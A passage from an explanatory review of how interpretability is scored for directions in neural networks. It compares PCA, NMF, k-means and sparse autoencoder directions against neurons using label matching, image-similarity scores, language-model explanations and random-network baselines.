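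In ResNet18, 125 of the 180 PCs that passed matched textures, compared with 26 of the 414 neurons that passed, even though the network's task was to recognise scenes. Broden's texture labels come from a separate collection of photographs, so some of the texture PCs may just distinguish those photographs from the rest. Using more PCs barely changed the number of concepts detected, which was 64 with 384 PCs, 65 with 448 and 63 with 512.

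The studies in which PCs did better than neurons relied on ordered rows in AlexNet and cluster counts in Inception-V3, neither of which required a match with a label. This may explain why the results above seem to contradict those studies.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't need labels. They cropped the detected region from 100 images per direction and used CLIP to compute the average distance between the crops, so a lower value means more similar crops. In Inception-V3, PCs scored 7.38 and neurons 7.35. The gap was wider in ResNet18, at 7.50 and 7.02. PCs thus match Broden's labels much less well than neurons do, but in some networks their crops are about as similar to one another as the neurons' crops are.

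PCA scored highest on S¹ in EfficientNet, with 48.0 against 40.4 for the learned directions. Its S² was only 3.1, so most of that score came from PCs that shared the same few labels. PCs also had the strongest average effect on class predictions in ResNet18 and ResNet50. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that less interpretable directions influence more classes because they combine several concepts. This fits PCA's high fidelity in the earlier tests. In VGG16, however, the learned directions had more influence than the PCs.

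NMF's results are less informative about the small sets of directions that people usually see. With nearly as many directions as neurons, NMF has little need to combine neurons, so its directions unsurprisingly score about the same as neurons. Colin and colleagues learned only ten directions at a time in the human forced-choice study, where NMF beat neurons.

### Similarity between a direction's top images

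*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* scores a direction without labels, by taking the five images with the largest projections onto it and averaging the similarity of every pair. The paper mainly measures similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in several layers of a separate network, such as AlexNet.

Unlike the IoU cut-off, this score falls sharply for mixtures. Suppose two images of the same concept have a similarity of 1 and any other two have 0. If a direction's top five images show A three times and B twice, only four of the ten pairs match, so the score is 0.4. If a direction represents "A rather than B", all five images show A and the score is 1.

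The researchers checked LPIPS against human answers from the forced-choice study of nine networks by Zimmermann and colleagues. For each trial, a program picked the query that most resembled one of the nine strongly activating images. Its choices agreed with people's in the first two of ResNet50's four parts, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The match was poor in the later parts, so the researchers limited the rest of their analysis of vision networks to an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

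They scored individual neurons and the directions found by PCA, ICA, NMF, k-means and sparse autoencoders. K-means had the best average score, −0.0159, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder. The scale is arbitrary, and higher is better. PCA's results appear only in a box plot, without an exact number.

This comparison probably favours k-means. The algorithm groups images with similar activations, and LPIPS also measures similarity between activations, so the top images of a cluster should score well even if the cluster has no clear meaning. The advantage of k-means over neurons was largest when the researchers measured similarity by colour and smallest when they used class labels. They also found a gap between clusters and neurons in untrained networks, so a higher score is not evidence that k-means has found something the network learned.

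A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on PCA. The researchers put the activations of all neurons in the layer on the same scale, added them in every possible pair, and compared each sum's score with that of the better neuron in the pair. Most sums scored lower, but a good fraction scored higher. Correlated pairs gained slightly more, which is mildly encouraging for PCA because its leading directions combine neurons that vary together. But some uncorrelated pairs also produced very coherent directions, and nothing in PCA favors combining neurons that don't vary together.

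### Explanations written by language models

Researchers who study language models often score a direction by how well a written explanation predicts its activations. They give a language model passages that strongly activate the direction, and it generates a description of what the passages have in common. The same model or another one then uses the description to predict the activation at each word in other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

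According to *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Huben and colleagues used this method on Pythia-70M, a small language model. They found that sparse autoencoder directions were less polysemantic than PCA or ICA directions, especially in early layers. In one layer, roughly the first 30 of 2,048 PCs tended to be highly interpretable, while later ones were no more interpretable than neurons. Testing only the first 30 would therefore make PCA look much better than testing all 2,048.

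*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adapts the method to images by dividing each one into a 4 by 4 grid and having a captioning model describe each square. A language model then reads the captions and activations for five strongly activating images, writes an explanation, and predicts the activations in ten other images.

Shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. The scores had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human participants who did the same task, but this figure comes from only 14 images and two directions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model predicted both directions better than people did on average (0.66 and 0.88, compared with 0.51 and 0.63), so its score may overstate how well a person would understand a direction.

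### Scores that don't respond to the labels

A useful score should get worse when someone corrupts the labels. Many common measures fail this check, as the table shows for the dog detector from earlier. In the second row, half the dog labels are missing at random. In the third row, 2,000 random pixels without dogs have dog labels. Recall is the share of pixels labelled as dog that the detector marks, and accuracy is the share of all pixels it gets right.

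| Labels | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 15% | 98.1% | 0.14 |
| Half missing | 30% | 15% | 98.8% | 0.11 |
| 2,000 wrong labels added | 61% | 8% | 96.1% | 0.07 |

Recall doesn't change when half the labels are missing, and precision barely changes when half the labels are wrong. Accuracy rises when labels are missing, because a negative answer such as "no dog" is counted as right more often. A good reason to prefer IoU is that it falls in both cases, though only slightly when labels are missing. High precision alone could mean only that a direction's label is very broad.

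### Scores that don't distinguish trained from random networks

A direction can also match its description without reflecting anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each direction. It then received passages with some words marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places.

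Trained and random networks scored similarly in many settings, particularly among the larger models. Giving the network fresh random noise in place of each word lowered the scores almost to chance. So the method can detect a complete lack of structure, but it can't distinguish structure learned in training from structure already present in the text.

Directions from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of words in later layers. A direction that responds to only one word is easy to explain, so it can score well without revealing much about the network.

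Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine baseline. For vision networks, one could score PCs and learned concept vectors on both the trained network and a copy with random weights, then compare how much training raises the scores of each. The k-means result above suggests that some of the gap between their scores would appear even without training.

### Scores that disagree with each other

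*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* also compares the explanation score with six other measures commonly used for sparse autoencoders, including reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and the similarity of a direction's top images. The comparison covers 27 combinations of three vision networks, three image collections and three kinds of autoencoder. Only three pairs of measures correlated more strongly than 0.6, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected.

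The explanation score and the image-similarity score were not correlated, although both are meant to measure how interpretable the directions are. The autoencoder with the best explanation score, 0.43, had an image-similarity score of 0.001, among the lowest. The one with the highest image-similarity score, 0.106, had an explanation score of only 0.16.

This is a good reason not to use one score to choose between PCA and a learned method. However, each of the 27 data points averages over many directions, and the image collections affect some measures more than others. The two scores could still agree on which directions within a single autoencoder are clearest. The study included no PCs, so it can't show which scores would favour them.

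The explanation score can also be high when an explanation doesn't indicate where in an image a direction is active, because the score pools five strongly activating images with five random ones. Suppose a direction is fully active in half the squares of the strongly activating images and nowhere else. An explanation that only identifies the right images would lead to predictions of full activation in every square of those five and none in the others. The correlation would be 0.58, higher than the average for any of the 27 autoencoders.

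Pooling also affected the results in one layer of Pythia-70M. Neurons and sparse autoencoder directions had similar scores when researchers pooled the strongly activating and random passages, but the autoencoder directions did better when researchers scored the two sets separately. Separate scores would be especially useful for PCs, whose activity may spread over most of an image.
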